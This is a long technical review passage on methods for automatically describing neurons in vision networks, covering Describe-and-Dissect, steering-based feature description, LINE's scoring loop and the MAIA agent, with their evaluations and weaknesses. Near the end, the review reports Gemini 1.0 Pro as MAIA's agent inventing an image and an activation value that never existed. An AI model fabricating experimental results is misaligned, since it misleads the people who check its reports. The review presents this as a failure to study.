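$$\mathrm{score}(j) = \bigl(N - \mathrm{Rank}(R_j)\bigr) \cdot E_j$$

*N* is the number of candidates (5). $R_j$ is the mean of the squared ranks of the candidate's five best images, so lower is better. Rank orders the candidates by $R_j$, with 1 for the lowest. $E_j$ is the average CLIP cosine similarity between the candidate's synthetic images and the neuron's original top-activating images.

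Suppose that candidate A's five best images have ranks 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8. The squares add up to 103, so their mean is 20.6. Candidate B's best images have ranks 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10, with a mean square of 56.4. The other three candidates do worse. A is in first place and has a factor of 5 − 1 = 4, while B is in second place and has a factor of 5 − 2 = 3. The outcome now depends on the image similarities, which are invented here:

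| Candidate | Mean squared rank | Factor | Image similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20.6 | 4 | 0.60 | 2.40 |
| B | 56.4 | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| B, with more similar images | 56.4 | 3 | 0.85 | 2.55 |

With a similarity of 0.75, B loses to A. With 0.85, B wins, although its images activate the neuron less.

Using only the five best images makes the score less sensitive to a few bad images. However, ranking the candidates by mean square discards how far apart they were. A's factor is 4 whether B came a very close second or B's images hardly activated the neuron. B beats A whenever its similarity is more than a third higher than A's. The candidate in last place has a factor of 0, so it cannot beat any candidate with a positive score, whatever its images look like.

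The similarity term may also work against the purpose of the test. Suppose the neuron responds to blue, A is "blue objects" and B is "underwater scenes". A's images activate the neuron more, but B's look more like the original photographs, which all show water. The similarity term therefore favours B in the kind of case that the synthetic images are supposed to resolve. Bai and colleagues recognise that similarity alone ignores how strongly the new images activate the neuron, so they use it only together with the ranks.

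Bai and colleagues also compared this rule with two simpler ones that leave out similarity. Volunteers rated the descriptions for neurons in four layers of ResNet-50 without knowing which rule had chosen each description. The average rating was 3.93 out of 5 for the combined rule, 3.91 for the squared ranks alone and 3.95 for a plain average of all ten ranks. These averages come from 276 ratings, excluding neurons that the raters could not interpret. The researchers conclude that the choice of rule makes little difference. If so, there is also little reason to keep the similarity term.

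One objection to this step is that synthetic images can look unlike anything the network saw in training. Bai and colleagues reply that a description should hold for every input. A neuron described as "car" should respond to all kinds of cars, and if it does not, the description should be more specific. This is a fair answer when the generator draws an unusual car, but not when it draws something other than a car, because the generator's mistake then gives a correct candidate a low rank.

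### How much does each part contribute?

Bai and colleagues tested the method by replacing or removing several of its parts. Some of the tests used output neurons and measured the CLIP similarity between the description and the class name. The table shows the tests that have a score for both versions.

| Change to the method | Neurons | Measure | Original | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP chooses a word for each image instead of BLIP writing a caption | 1,000 output neurons | Similarity to class name | 0.760 | 0.758 |
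| GPT-4 Turbo replaces GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26 output neurons | Similarity to class name | 0.638 | 0.761 |
| LLaMA2 replaces GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26 output neurons | Similarity to class name | 0.638 | 0.741 |
| The first candidate replaces the selected one | 200 hidden neurons | Human rating out of 5 | 3.97 | 3.84 |

Replacing captions with single words made surprisingly little difference for output neurons. When CLIP chose one of 20,000 common English words for each image and GPT-3.5 summarised the words, the score dropped by only 0.002, even though labels expressing no concept counted as 0, according to the March 2024 version. Single words may be enough for these neurons because class names are mostly nouns. Bai and colleagues argue that full captions matter more in hidden layers, where GPT-3.5 sometimes found nothing in common between the single words. They support this with examples, not a score,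 so the benefit of open-ended captions is plausible but unmeasured in this comparison.

Replacing BLIP with its successor, BLIP-2, gave similar descriptions for 200 hidden neurons. The average CLIP similarity between the two versions was 0.870. Bai and colleagues report this as "87.0% similarity", but it is not the percentage of descriptions that agreed. Elsewhere, they treat two labels as repeats when their similarity exceeds 0.81, so 0.870 suggests that the two versions usually expressed about the same idea. In some early layers, however, BLIP-2 missed simple visual properties that BLIP had caught, and the final descriptions became vague.

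The comparison of language models covers only 26 neurons, so it is weaker evidence for using a better model than it appears. GPT-3.5 scored 0.638 on those neurons but 0.760 on all 1,000 output neurons, which is about the same as GPT-4 Turbo's 0.761 on the 26. The 26 neurons may have been unusually hard for GPT-3.5, or something may have gone wrong in that run. Bai and colleagues state that both replacements improved every measure, but with LLaMA2 the BERTScore fell slightly, from 0.817 to 0.811. They kept GPT-3.5 for their main experiments because GPT-4 Turbo cost twenty times as much.

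Removing the selection step lowered the average human rating from 3.97 to 3.84. Selection made no difference in layer 1 but raised ratings by 0.23, 0.24 and 0.11 in layers 2, 3 and 4. Bai and colleagues suggest that the five candidates for a layer 1 neuron are often similar because such neurons respond to a narrower range of simple patterns. In layer 2, selection changed one neuron's description from "Visual Elements" to "colorful festive settings".

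A gain of 0.13 is small for a step that requires fifty synthetic images per neuron, but the human ratings may not capture the step's main benefit. Raters judged how well a description fitted the top-activating images, whereas the step uses synthetic images to test whether the description also holds elsewhere. If selection replaced "underwater scenes" with a more accurate "blue objects", raters looking at ten underwater photographs might well prefer "underwater scenes".

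### Cost and failures

Describe-and-Dissect takes an average of 38.8 seconds per neuron on a Tesla V100 graphics card. The four layers of ResNet-50 that Bai and colleagues studied have 3,840 neurons, so describing all of them would take about 41 hours. CLIP-Dissect processed five layers of the same network in under four minutes, though possibly on different hardware. Bai and colleagues had not optimised their code for speed, and they note that skipping the selection step saves time.

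Repeated runs can also give somewhat different results, because GPT-3.5 does not always write the same label. In one study of land-cover networks, this slightly changed the number of neurons removed. CLIP-Dissect avoids this problem because it does not generate text.

Online raters preferred the method's descriptions to those of three earlier methods, but Bai and colleagues also published several failures. For a neuron in layer 3 with no clear common theme, the method wrote "patterned items", which is hard to call wrong but gives almost no information. Another neuron in layer 3 probably responded to animal ears, but the description left out the ears and added that the animals were resting. In layer 4, the method missed line patterns because the lines were part of natural scenes, which the captions presumably described.

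The last two failures are expected from a method that turns images into text before comparing them. Bai and colleagues expect the same problem with properties that people seldom mention in captions, such as contrast or the position of things in an image. A better language model would not solve this, because the text it receives lacks that information.

The labels are not all generic, however. Bai and colleagues took 500 random pairs of output neurons and measured how similar each pair's top-activating images were and how similar their descriptions were. The correlation between the two measures was 0.44, so neurons with similar images tended to get similar descriptions, though the relationship was far from perfect.

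Polysemantic neurons are harder to describe because the basic method returns only one short description. Bai and colleagues also tried returning several of the highest-scoring candidates, unless they were too similar to one another. For one neuron in layer 2, the combined labels covered polka dots, metal textures and the mostly black-and-white coloring of both. This works only if the candidates include the different concepts. GPT-3.5 writes every candidate to fit most of the captions, so a concept that appears in only two of ten images may never become a candidate.

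### One model that reads the images directly

A multimodal model can look at all of a neuron's top-activating images together and write the description itself. Bai and colleagues tried this in the journal version of their paper by replacing both BLIP and GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o. They published only examples. In many of them, GPT-4o's descriptions were about as good as the original pair's, and in some the pair did better because BLIP had captioned the images more accurately. They concluded that two specialised models can have an advantage over one general model. Both GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 are now old, so these examples are weak evidence of what current models could do.

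In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) tested the single-model approach on a much larger scale. They studied the image encoders of two multimodal models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B. An image encoder turns a picture into vectors that the language model takes as input. Because single neurons are often polysemantic, the researchers instead described the features of a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a larger set of features, few of them active at once. Each autoencoder had 8,192 features, of which 25 could be active at any one patch of an image. Like a neuron, a feature has an activation for every image, so one can find its top-activating images in the same way.

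Ferrando and colleagues gave the top five images for each feature to the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the multimodal model that the encoder belonged to. They asked for one sentence about the element highlighted in the images and told the model to "favor a more general interpretation". They tried two ways of highlighting the element, either masking every patch where the feature was inactive or laying a green heatmap over the patches where it was active.

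Unlike Describe-and-Dissect, this approach lets the model notice something the images share even if no caption would mention it, such as a texture or a position. The model can also see where the feature was active while the rest of the picture stays visible, which a crop does not allow. The process takes one request per feature instead of a caption for every image and several summaries. But it is harder to tell why a description is wrong, because a single model produces no captions to check. In Describe-and-Dissect, one can read the captions to see whether BLIP missed the ears or GPT-3.5 ignored them.

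The heatmaps led the multimodal model to describe the wrong part of some images. Ferrando and colleagues looked at the 300 features for which the standard descriptions and those from a second method, explained below, differed most in how well they matched the active regions. The second method often described part of the background, such as branches, where the multimodal model had described an animal in front of it. For example, the multimodal model described one feature as "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", although the feature apparently responded to the branches. Gemma 3 made this mistake with 125 of the 300 features when the images had heatmaps and with 23 when they had masks. The paper gives the first figure as 47.7%, but 125 out of 300 is 41.7%. Neither percentage applies to features in general, because Ferrando and colleagues chose the features on which the two methods differed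 most.

Masks hide the bird, so it makes sense that they reduce the problem, but they did not give better descriptions overall. Ferrando and colleagues made synthetic images from each description and measured the AUC by comparing them with random ImageNet photographs. In the middle layer of Gemma 3's encoder, the AUC was 0.723 with masks and 0.791 with heatmaps. In InternVL3 the two were nearly equal, at 0.768 and 0.775. This may be because masks also remove context that the model needs to recognise what is visible. Bai and colleagues had the same difficulty with very tight crops.

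### Describing a feature without its top images

The second method uses no top-activating images at all. Ferrando and colleagues give the multimodal model a plain white image and change the encoder's internal vectors while it processes that image. At every position in the chosen layer, they add the feature's own vector:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha w_i$$

Here *h* is the encoder's vector at that position, $w_i$ is the vector of feature *i*, and $\alpha$, chosen by trials on 500 features, sets the strength of the change. Changing the vector this way is called steering. If the feature stands for branches, the language model should describe branches even though the image is blank.

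Ferrando and colleagues also combined the two approaches by steering the encoder while it processed the top five images. The AUC for each version was as follows:

| Encoder and layer | Top images, masks | Top images, heatmaps | Steering on a blank image | Both, masks | Both, heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, middle | 0.723 | 0.791 | 0.675 | 0.788 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 3, later | 0.782 | 0.857 | 0.773 | 0.810 | 0.908 |
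| InternVL3, middle | 0.768 | 0.775 | 0.655 | 0.823 | 0.833 |

Steering alone had the lowest AUC in every row, and combining it with heatmaps gave the highest. In the later layer of Gemma 3, however, steering alone best matched the regions where the feature was active, scoring 0.204 compared with 0.196 and 0.183 for the combined versions, although Ferrando and colleagues describe the combination as best on all their measures. Heatmaps led to descriptions of animals instead of backgrounds for 116 of the 300 selected features, and the combination had much of this tendency too.

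A language model given a blank image might make something up. Without steering, the two smaller versions of Gemma 3 correctly described a white space, but the 27-billion-parameter version described a stylised bird in flight. To test whether steered descriptions were more than inventions, Ferrando and colleagues replaced the feature vectors with random vectors of the same length. For 1,000 features, the AUC was 0.691 with the real vectors and 0.439 with the random ones. A description unrelated to the feature should score around 0.5, so the real vectors did pass on some information about what the features represent, although any individual description may still be an invention.

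Comparing descriptions from the two sources is one way to catch such cases. When steering and the top-activating images led to similar descriptions, those based on the top images generally scored better on the tests with synthetic images. The two methods can fail for different reasons, since a bird in the top photographs cannot influence what the model writes about a blank image. Agreement between them is therefore more informative than agreement between captioning models such as BLIP and BLIP-2, which would both caption the same misleading photographs.

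Steering also takes less computation. Ferrando and colleagues estimate that computation grows with the number of tokens, the units in which the model processes its input. Each image takes up 4,096 tokens in Gemma 3, so five images need 20,480, while the single blank image used for steering needs 4,096. Steering also avoids running a whole probing dataset through the encoder to find the top images, although this search has to happen only once for all features. The descriptions improved with larger versions of Gemma 3, from 4 billion parameters to 12 and 27 billion.

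Steering works only if a language model can already read the encoder's output. An ordinary ImageNet classifier such as ResNet-50 has no language model attached, so nothing can describe the steered image. A multimodal model can still describe these networks' neurons from their top-activating images, because it needs only the images, not the networks' internal vectors.

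## What is gained when a system tests and revises its own descriptions?

Describe-and-Dissect uses synthetic images to choose among five candidate descriptions, but it does not use the results to write a new one. If all five are wrong, it still selects the best of them. Other systems repeatedly propose a description, measure how strongly the neuron responds to matching images, and use the result to propose the next description. LINE follows the same steps in every round, while MAIA gives a multimodal model a set of tools and lets it decide which experiment to run next.

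### LINE: a scoreboard and ten more guesses

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) describes one neuron at a time. It keeps a scoreboard, a list of concepts with their scores, and tries to add a concept that scores higher than those already listed.

1. The network processes 50 labelled photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. LINE puts the five classes with the highest average activation on the scoreboard, along with five random classes for variety.
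2. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, reads the scoreboard and proposes one new concept of one to three words.
3. Stable Diffusion XL makes five images of the concept with varied camera angles and lighting.
4. The network processes the five images. Their mean activation becomes the concept's score, and the concept joins the scoreboard.
5. LINE repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has done ten rounds.
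6. The language model receives the three best concepts and proposes one that sums them up, which LINE scores in the same way.

LINE uses the concept with the highest score as the description. It chooses the summary only if images generated from the summary activate the neuron more than those of every other concept. LINE also generates images for the ten starting labels and uses them to rescore those labels, so that all concepts are scored on synthetic images.

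Written as a formula, the score of concept *t* is

$$s_t = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} a(x_i^t)$$

where $a(x_i^t)$ is the neuron's activation for the *i*-th image of the concept. If five images had activations of 1.9, 1.6, 1.5, 1.3 and 1.0, the score would be 1.46. Zaigrajew and colleagues chose the mean over the AUC because the AUC often reaches its ceiling. Once all five images activate the neuron more than every control image, the AUC is 1, and a better concept cannot raise it. The mean can keep rising, so it still tells the language model which direction is promising.

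Llama 3.1 8B has to guess what the high-scoring concepts share and the low-scoring ones lack. It receives no images, only the concepts' names and scores, a list of its own earlier proposals that it must not repeat, and four worked examples. In one example, "soccer ball", "ladybug", "dice" and "dalmatian" have high scores and the right answer is "polka dots". Describe-and-Dissect gives its language model a similar task with captions, but the captions have no scores and the model gets no second attempt.

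### From "pool table" to "weightlifting"

Zaigrajew and colleagues published every round for neuron 1255, in the last pooled layer of a ResNet-50 trained to recognise places. The best labels on the starting scoreboard were "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72), "barbell" (0.62) and "parallel bars" (0.35). The other six ranged from a breed of dog to chocolate sauce and scored between 0.06 and 0.27. The language model then made these proposals:

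| Round | Proposed concept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | parallel bars | 0.35 |
| 2 | flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | weightlifting | **1.46** |
| 4 | bar | 0.10 |
| 5 | weighted axis | 0.16 |
| 6 | iron | 0.23 |
| 7 | heavy bar | 0.18 |
| 8 | dumbbell | 0.72 |
| 9 | barbell | 0.62 |
| 10 | weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 |

For a neuron that responds to dumbbells and barbells, "weightlifting" scored 66% higher than "pool table", the best starting label. ImageNet has no "weightlifting" class, so a method that chose only from ImageNet's class names could not have found this label. A person would probably also call it the better description.

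The other rounds were much less productive. Three of the ten proposals were already on the scoreboard, and they received the same scores again because LINE always generates the same images for the same concept. These repeats were probably possible because the list of forbidden concepts contains only the language model's own proposals, not the starting labels. Four other proposals were parts or properties of gym equipment, such as "iron" and "weighted axis", and scored below 0.25. The image generator drew "weighted axis" poorly, so its score is weak evidence about the neuron.

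Even in the successful round, the language model's reasoning was odd. It wrote that pool tables, dumbbells and barbells suggested exercise equipment on a flat surface, and that their common thread was the use of weights, though pool tables have nothing to do with weights. The proposal was still useful because it was tested against the activations that followed, so the reasoning behind it did not have to be sound. This is an advantage over a single pass, in which a plausible explanation would have gone straight into the description.

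However, the loop never explained the pool table. After "flat surface" failed in round 2, every proposal concerned weights or bars. Zaigrajew and colleagues give this as an example of the language model following only the best-scoring path and missing other things the neuron may respond to. The network was trained on places, so a simpler possibility is that the neuron responds to indoor rooms for recreation, including gyms and games rooms. Synthetic photographs of weightlifting probably show more of a gym than photographs of a single dumbbell do, which would fit their higher score. The loop did not test "gym" or "games room" in any of its ten rounds.

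The summary step did return to the pool table, but its description, "table-based exercise", is hardly an improvement. The language model's explanation was that weightlifting and pool both involve physical activity with a table. Zaigrajew and colleagues consider the phrase a good higher-level summary of the neuron, but it seems more like an attempt to fit two unlike things into one phrase, and its images activated the neuron less than images of pool tables did.

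### How much do the extra rounds add?

Across all the networks tested, LINE's language model supplied the winning label for about 25% of neurons, with a high of 44% in one network. For the other three-quarters, the final description was an ImageNet class name from the starting scoreboard, even though LINE can write free-form descriptions.

To measure the benefit of the loop, Zaigrajew and colleagues compared the full method with a version that simply took the best starting label. They used the AUC on new synthetic images and a correlation score. For the correlation score, a separate model predicts the neuron's activations on ordinary photographs from the description, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. Averaged over six networks, the results were as follows:

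| Version | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Best starting label only | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| Full LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| Full LINE, top three concepts joined | 0.96 | 0.072 |

The loop clearly improved the AUC but hardly changed the correlation. In three of the six networks, the best starting label had a higher correlation than the loop's final label. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute this to their scoring rule, which is closer to the AUC than to the correlation. The loop finds concepts whose synthetic images activate the neuron strongly, but it is much less clear that these concepts also predict how the neuron behaves on a wide range of photographs.

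Joining the three best concepts with "and" raised the correlation far more than the ten rounds of revision did, which suggests that keeping only the best concept discards useful information. For example, LINE labelled one neuron in an ImageNet ResNet-50 "geyser", which scored 3.77, but "oxygen mask" came second with 2.90. Only 1% of ImageNet photographs activate that neuron above 2.23, so the images of oxygen masks were also well above its usual range. Zaigrajew and colleagues did not make joining concepts their main method because the resulting descriptions can become complicated or consist of synonyms.

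They also doubled the number of rounds to 20 for 100 neurons in each of two place-recognition networks. The best score rose quickly for the first five or six rounds, more slowly until about round 15, and very little after that, so stopping after ten rounds misses some improvement. But a flat curve does not mean the system has found the best description, since the language model may be repeating variations of one idea, as it did with the bars and weights.

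### The labels that LINE starts from

LINE needs no training, but it starts from a word list and labelled images. The list is the 1,000 ImageNet class names, and finding the five best classes requires photographs sorted by class. These labels are easy to get for ordinary objects, but X-rays or satellite pictures would require another labelled collection or a different way to fill the scoreboard.

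The method can still work with a shorter starting list. When Zaigrajew and colleagues kept a random 10% of the ImageNet class names, the AUC fell by between 0.02 and 0.06, depending on the network. The language model then supplied up to 58% of the winning labels, so the loop partly made up for the worse start. However, a random tenth of the names still covers a wide mixture of animals and objects, which makes it an easier start than a list from the wrong field.

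LINE can miss a neuron's feature when its starting labels are unrelated to the neuron. In a test on features that a classifier uses to recognise a class even though they are not part of the object, LINE described one neuron for the class "bathing cap" as "graduation attire". LINE's images activated the neuron less than those of a competing method that optimises prompts with gradients. Zaigrajew and colleagues believe that LINE never found the real feature because none of the ImageNet labels were close to it and it was hard to put into words. "Graduation attire" is therefore not a reliable description of what the neuron detects.

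Recovering from poor initial labels can be hard because only the scores guide the language model. If every label scores badly, the differences between scores may be mostly noise, but the model will still base its next suggestions on them. Starting from captions of the neuron's top-activating images could avoid this problem without any labels, but it would also bring back the captioning errors that LINE avoids.

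### MAIA: an agent that chooses its own experiments

LINE can test only how strongly a neuron responds to images of a concept. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) designed MAIA to run other kinds of tests too. MAIA is an agent, a model that can call tools and use the results to decide what to do next. The model is GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that accepts images. It writes short Python programs to test the network under study and receives the results.

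Its programs can use these tools:

- One finds the 15 images in the ImageNet validation set that activate the neuron most and highlights the regions responsible.
- Another generates new images from text prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5.
- An editing tool, InstructPix2Pix, changes an image according to a written instruction, such as "replace the dog with a lion".
- A fresh copy of GPT-4V, which has no access to the current hypotheses, can describe the highlighted regions or summarise what several images share.
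- A log stores images and activations so that later experiments can use them.

The agent can also submit any image to the neuron and receive the neuron's activation and a highlighted version of the image. MAIA takes the maximum of the activation map as the activation, not the mean.

Image editing is the most important addition. Suppose a neuron responds to grass only when it is near animals, like the neuron used to introduce MILAN. Photographs of dogs on lawns would activate it, and so might synthetic images made from the prompt "dogs on grass". Neither result would show whether the neuron responds to the dog, the grass or the combination. With an editing tool, the system can replace the dog with a bench but keep the lawn, or replace the lawn with a carpet but keep the dog. If both edits lower the activation, the neuron depends on both.

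### How an investigation proceeds

MAIA often begins with the 15 photographs that most activate a neuron. GPT-4V summarises what they have in common and lists hypotheses, with instructions to include both general and very specific ones. It then writes a program to test the hypotheses.

The instructions include a short example of such a program, which generates an image of "a dog standing on the grass" and a second version with a cat in place of the dog. It measures the neuron's activation for both, asks the fresh copy of GPT-4V to describe the regions that activated the neuron, and stores everything in the log. Suppose, for illustration, that the activation is 9 for the dog image. If it is 8.5 for the cat image, "dogs" is too narrow, and the next experiment could test other animals or an empty lawn. If it is 2, "dogs" remains plausible, and the next experiment could vary the breed or the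 setting. A single-pass method doesn't use each result to decide what to test next.

In one published investigation, GPT-4V tested whether a neuron's response to a bow tie depended on who was wearing it. It generated images of a bow tie on a pet and on a child. In another experiment, it added antelope horns to a horse. A normal probing dataset would contain few such images, if any.

After each experiment, GPT-4V revises its list and writes the next program. When it judges that a hypothesis has been tested enough, it stops and returns a longer description and a short label. If the neuron responds to several unrelated things, its instructions are to list them all, joined by "OR". This makes MAIA better suited to polysemantic neurons than LINE, which returns only its highest-scoring concept.

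### Tests on neurons with known behaviour

Nobody knows the correct description of most hidden neurons, so Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 artificial neurons. Each combines two existing models. Grounded DINO looks for a named thing in an image and returns a confidence value, which serves as the activation. SAM, a model that outlines objects, then marks where the thing is. The names of the things to look for come from the human descriptions that Hernandez and colleagues collected for MILAN.

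Some of the artificial neurons respond to one concept, such as stripes. Others respond to either of two concepts, such as trains or instruments. A third group responds to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog only when there is also a leash. MAIA investigated all of them with its usual tools, except that the top-activating images came from CC3M, a collection of captioned web images.

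Online workers saw each neuron's true label and two descriptions, and chose the description closer to the label. For a neuron that detected tails, the choice might be between "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". The workers preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's in 73% of cases. Human experts had also described a quarter of the neurons. For those neurons, the workers preferred MAIA's descriptions to the experts' in 53% of cases, and the experts' to MILAN's in 83%.

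Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that the workers slightly preferred MAIA to the experts, but the data are too few to support this. A quarter of the 85 neurons is about 21, so ten workers for each comparison would give about 210 choices. The 95% confidence interval for the share favoring MAIA would then be roughly 46% to 60%, even if all the choices were independent. The paper gives an interval of only ±0.1 percentage points, which is close to what one would get by mistakenly reporting the variance. As far as one can tell, MAIA and the experts did about equally well in this test.

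The artificial neurons are also easier to describe than real ones. Rott Shaham and colleagues kept only concepts that Grounded DINO and SAM could detect reliably, so every neuron could be described correctly in a few ordinary words. They point out that real neurons may detect edges, or the spoke-like pattern shared by flowers and bicycle wheels, which these two models cannot imitate. The test shows that MAIA can recover a clear concept when there is one, but it gives less evidence about neurons whose behaviour is vague or mixed.

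### Comparison with human experts on real neurons

Rott Shaham and colleagues also ran MAIA on 100 neurons from each of three networks: a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, the vision transformer DINO, and a CLIP image encoder. Eight interpretability researchers described a quarter of the neurons with the same tools and instructions as MAIA. They needed a median of seven interactions per neuron, but as many as 39 for difficult ones.

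To compare the descriptions, the researchers had GPT-4 write seven image prompts for each description that should activate the neuron if the description was right, and seven that should not. For "intricate masks", one prompt in the first group was for a Venetian mask, and one in the second was for a red bus. The researchers pooled the prompts written for the MILAN, MAIA and expert descriptions, which gave 42 per neuron. A second copy of GPT-4 then chose the seven prompts that best fitted each description and the seven that fitted it least. DALL-E 3, another image generator, turned the chosen prompts into images, and the researchers measured the neuron's activations.

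Pooling the prompts can reveal incomplete descriptions. If a neuron responds to trains and dogs but its description mentions only trains, GPT-4 may choose a dog as an unrelated image. The dog image will activate the neuron and reduce the difference between the two groups. This works only if another description in the pool mentions dogs.

The main comparison is with MILAN, but an appendix also includes CLIP-Dissect. The table gives the average activation for matching images minus the average for unrelated ones:

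| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1.57 | 2.23 | 2.17 | 2.81 |
| DINO | 1.35 | 0.64 | 2.15 | 2.20 |
| CLIP | 1.05 | 1.81 | 1.66 | 1.40 |

For MAIA on DINO, the printed average for unrelated images does not match the values for the separate layers, so the difference here is calculated from the layer values.

MAIA did better than MILAN on all three networks. On two of them, it had no clear advantage over CLIP-Dissect, which chooses a word in a single pass. Its large lead over CLIP-Dissect on the third, DINO, comes mostly from one layer, where its matching images averaged 6.31 and those of CLIP-Dissect 0.81. Rott Shaham and colleagues argue, fairly, that describing single neurons uses only part of what MAIA can do, but the results suggest that for this task a method that takes very little compute can sometimes do as well as an agent.

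The experts' difference was higher than MAIA's on ResNet-152 and lower on CLIP. These averages are hard to compare directly because the experts described only 25 neurons per network. Another test used the same neurons for all the descriptions. Participants read one description and chose which of four groups of photographs activated the neuron strongly, so a random guess would be right 25% of the time.

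| Network | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 66.0% | 78.5% | 85.5% |
| DINO | 48.0% | 67.4% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 57.2% | 65.2% | 69.6% |

The experts' descriptions were the most useful for all three networks. MAIA's came second, well behind the experts' on DINO. This test is probably the better evidence on how MAIA compares with people, because it used real photographs and no language model had to interpret the descriptions first.

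Rott Shaham and colleagues also removed some of MAIA's tools. When it could use only the top-activating photographs, images matching its descriptions had an average activation of 3.53 on ResNet-152, 1.48 on DINO and 2.34 on CLIP. With DALL-E 3 as its image generator, the averages were 4.64, 1.88 and 4.34. They infer that experiments help and that better tools would help more. The size of the gain is uncertain because DALL-E 3 also made the test images, and descriptions developed with one generator may suit that generator's pictures especially well. Zaigrajew and colleagues found a related effect with LINE, whose AUC fell when its generator differed from the test's.

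### Where MAIA goes wrong

Many failures start with the tools that generate and edit images. Stable Diffusion might draw a flag when the prompt asks for a flagpole without one. InstructPix2Pix sometimes leaves an object in place, changes the wrong one or alters too much of the picture. Rott Shaham and colleagues therefore told GPT-4V to ask for replacements, such as replacing a bow tie with a plain shirt, rather than removals. The tools still made mistakes, which sometimes led to a wrong description, because an activation is weak evidence if the image does not show what the agent asked for.

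GPT-4V also tends to stop too early. In one investigation, it generated an underwater image that activated the neuron more than any of the top photographs, then returned a very specific description based on that image without testing anything else. Rott Shaham and colleagues call this confirmation bias and conclude that MAIA still needs human supervision.

MAIA's instructions may contribute to the problem. They tell GPT-4V to update its hypotheses only if an image has a higher activation than earlier ones, but a low activation is often more informative. If a neuron labelled "underwater scenes" does not respond to a clear photograph of a shipwreck in green water, the description needs to change. The log also contains a reminder to continue while activations remain below those of the top photographs, so a single very strong image can remove a reason to continue. This may have happened with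 the underwater image.

The fresh copy of GPT-4V offers some protection because it describes images without access to the current hypothesis. But the agent decides when to use it, and Rott Shaham and colleagues observed that the agent mainly did so after a hypothesis had failed or when the images were complicated. An independent description would be most useful when a hypothesis seems to be succeeding, so the agent could be required to get one before stopping.

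Other models did worse than GPT-4V in the same role. LLaVA-Next, an open model, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro often described images when they should have revised their hypotheses. Both also copied the example of a dog on the grass instead of designing new experiments. After one experiment with that dog, Gemini reported a cat lying on the grass and an activation of 14.21, neither of which existed. These models are from 2023 and early 2024, so their failures are not a good guide to current models, but they show why a person may need to check an agent's reported results against the log.

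### Open models and later agents

In 2025, Lopez Camuñas, Li and colleagues presented OpenMAIA at a NeurIPS workshop. This version of MAIA uses open models, so it does not depend on a company's paid service. Zaigrajew and colleagues describe OpenMAIA and MAIA as complex systems whose results are harder to follow than LINE's scoreboard. LINE's fixed steps are easier to inspect, but Zaigrajew and colleagues tested neither agent, so their results do not show whether a system that chooses its own experiments produces better descriptions than a simple loop.

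*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) introduces SAIA, an agent built on MAIA's code for finding out which visual attributes a model relies on. SAIA can run several blocks of code in one experiment and reuse variables from earlier ones, whereas MAIA had to put each experiment into a single function. SAIA can also display intermediate results in any form it needs and use newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These changes make it easier to build on an earlier result, but they do not by themselves stop an agent from settling on a hypothesis too soon.

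By October 2026, researchers were using this kind of agent as a component of larger systems. In *AnyBottle* (2026), an agent based on MAIA uses multimodal models running on local computers to label the features of sparse autoencoders. It has up to 25 rounds, and its instructions call for small experiments with one to three prompts or edits at a time. Small experiments take up less of a model's limited input, but one image per condition is weak evidence when the generator is unreliable.

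Similar loops exist for language models. *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* reports that such a loop produces better explanations than a single pass.

*Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) applies related tools to models that predict the responses of neurons in macaque visual cortex, but each description is written in a single pass, and new images are used only to check it. For 96.1% of the neurons in V4, a mid-level visual area, images generated from the description produced a predicted response above the 95th percentile for natural images, compared with about 10% for random images.

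### Cost, repeatability and one-sided tests

LINE took an average of 381 to 534 seconds per neuron, depending on the network, on A100 and H100 graphics cards, about 10 to 14 times as long as Describe-and-Dissect took on an older card. The average for the ResNet-50 trained on Places365 was 411 seconds, so the 2,048 neurons in that network's last pooled layer would take nearly ten days on one card. Several minutes per neuron may be acceptable for a few neurons that matter to a particular decision, but it is slow for surveying a whole network, especially if three-quarters of the neurons keep a starting label.

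Image generation accounts for 88% of LINE's time and the language model for about 8%, so Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest running fewer rounds or using a faster image generator. A better language model might waste fewer rounds on repeats, and even if it took three times as long as Llama 3.1 8B, the total time would rise by only about 16%. Running the loop only for neurons whose best starting label scores poorly could also save time.

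Fixed random seeds make LINE's scores repeatable, but not its proposals. The language model samples its answers, and processing the neurons in a different order can slightly change the results. Removing the randomness made the model propose the same concepts repeatedly. With an agent such as MAIA, two runs may also differ in their experiments, not just their wording. It would make sense to run such an agent more than once on an important neuron and check whether the descriptions agree.

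LINE's scoring rule can favour descriptions that are too narrow, and more rounds cannot solve this. LINE tests a concept only on images that are supposed to match it, and keeps the concept with the highest mean activation. Suppose a neuron responds to all dogs with an activation of about 4, but to poodles with 5. "Poodles" will beat "dogs", although "dogs" is the better description. The summary step is meant to counter this, but its proposals are scored the same way. For a neuron in DINOv3, a newer vision transformer, "hare" scored 1.25 and the summary "mammal" only 0.69. "Mammal" may well have been too broad, but the rule would also penalise a correct summary.

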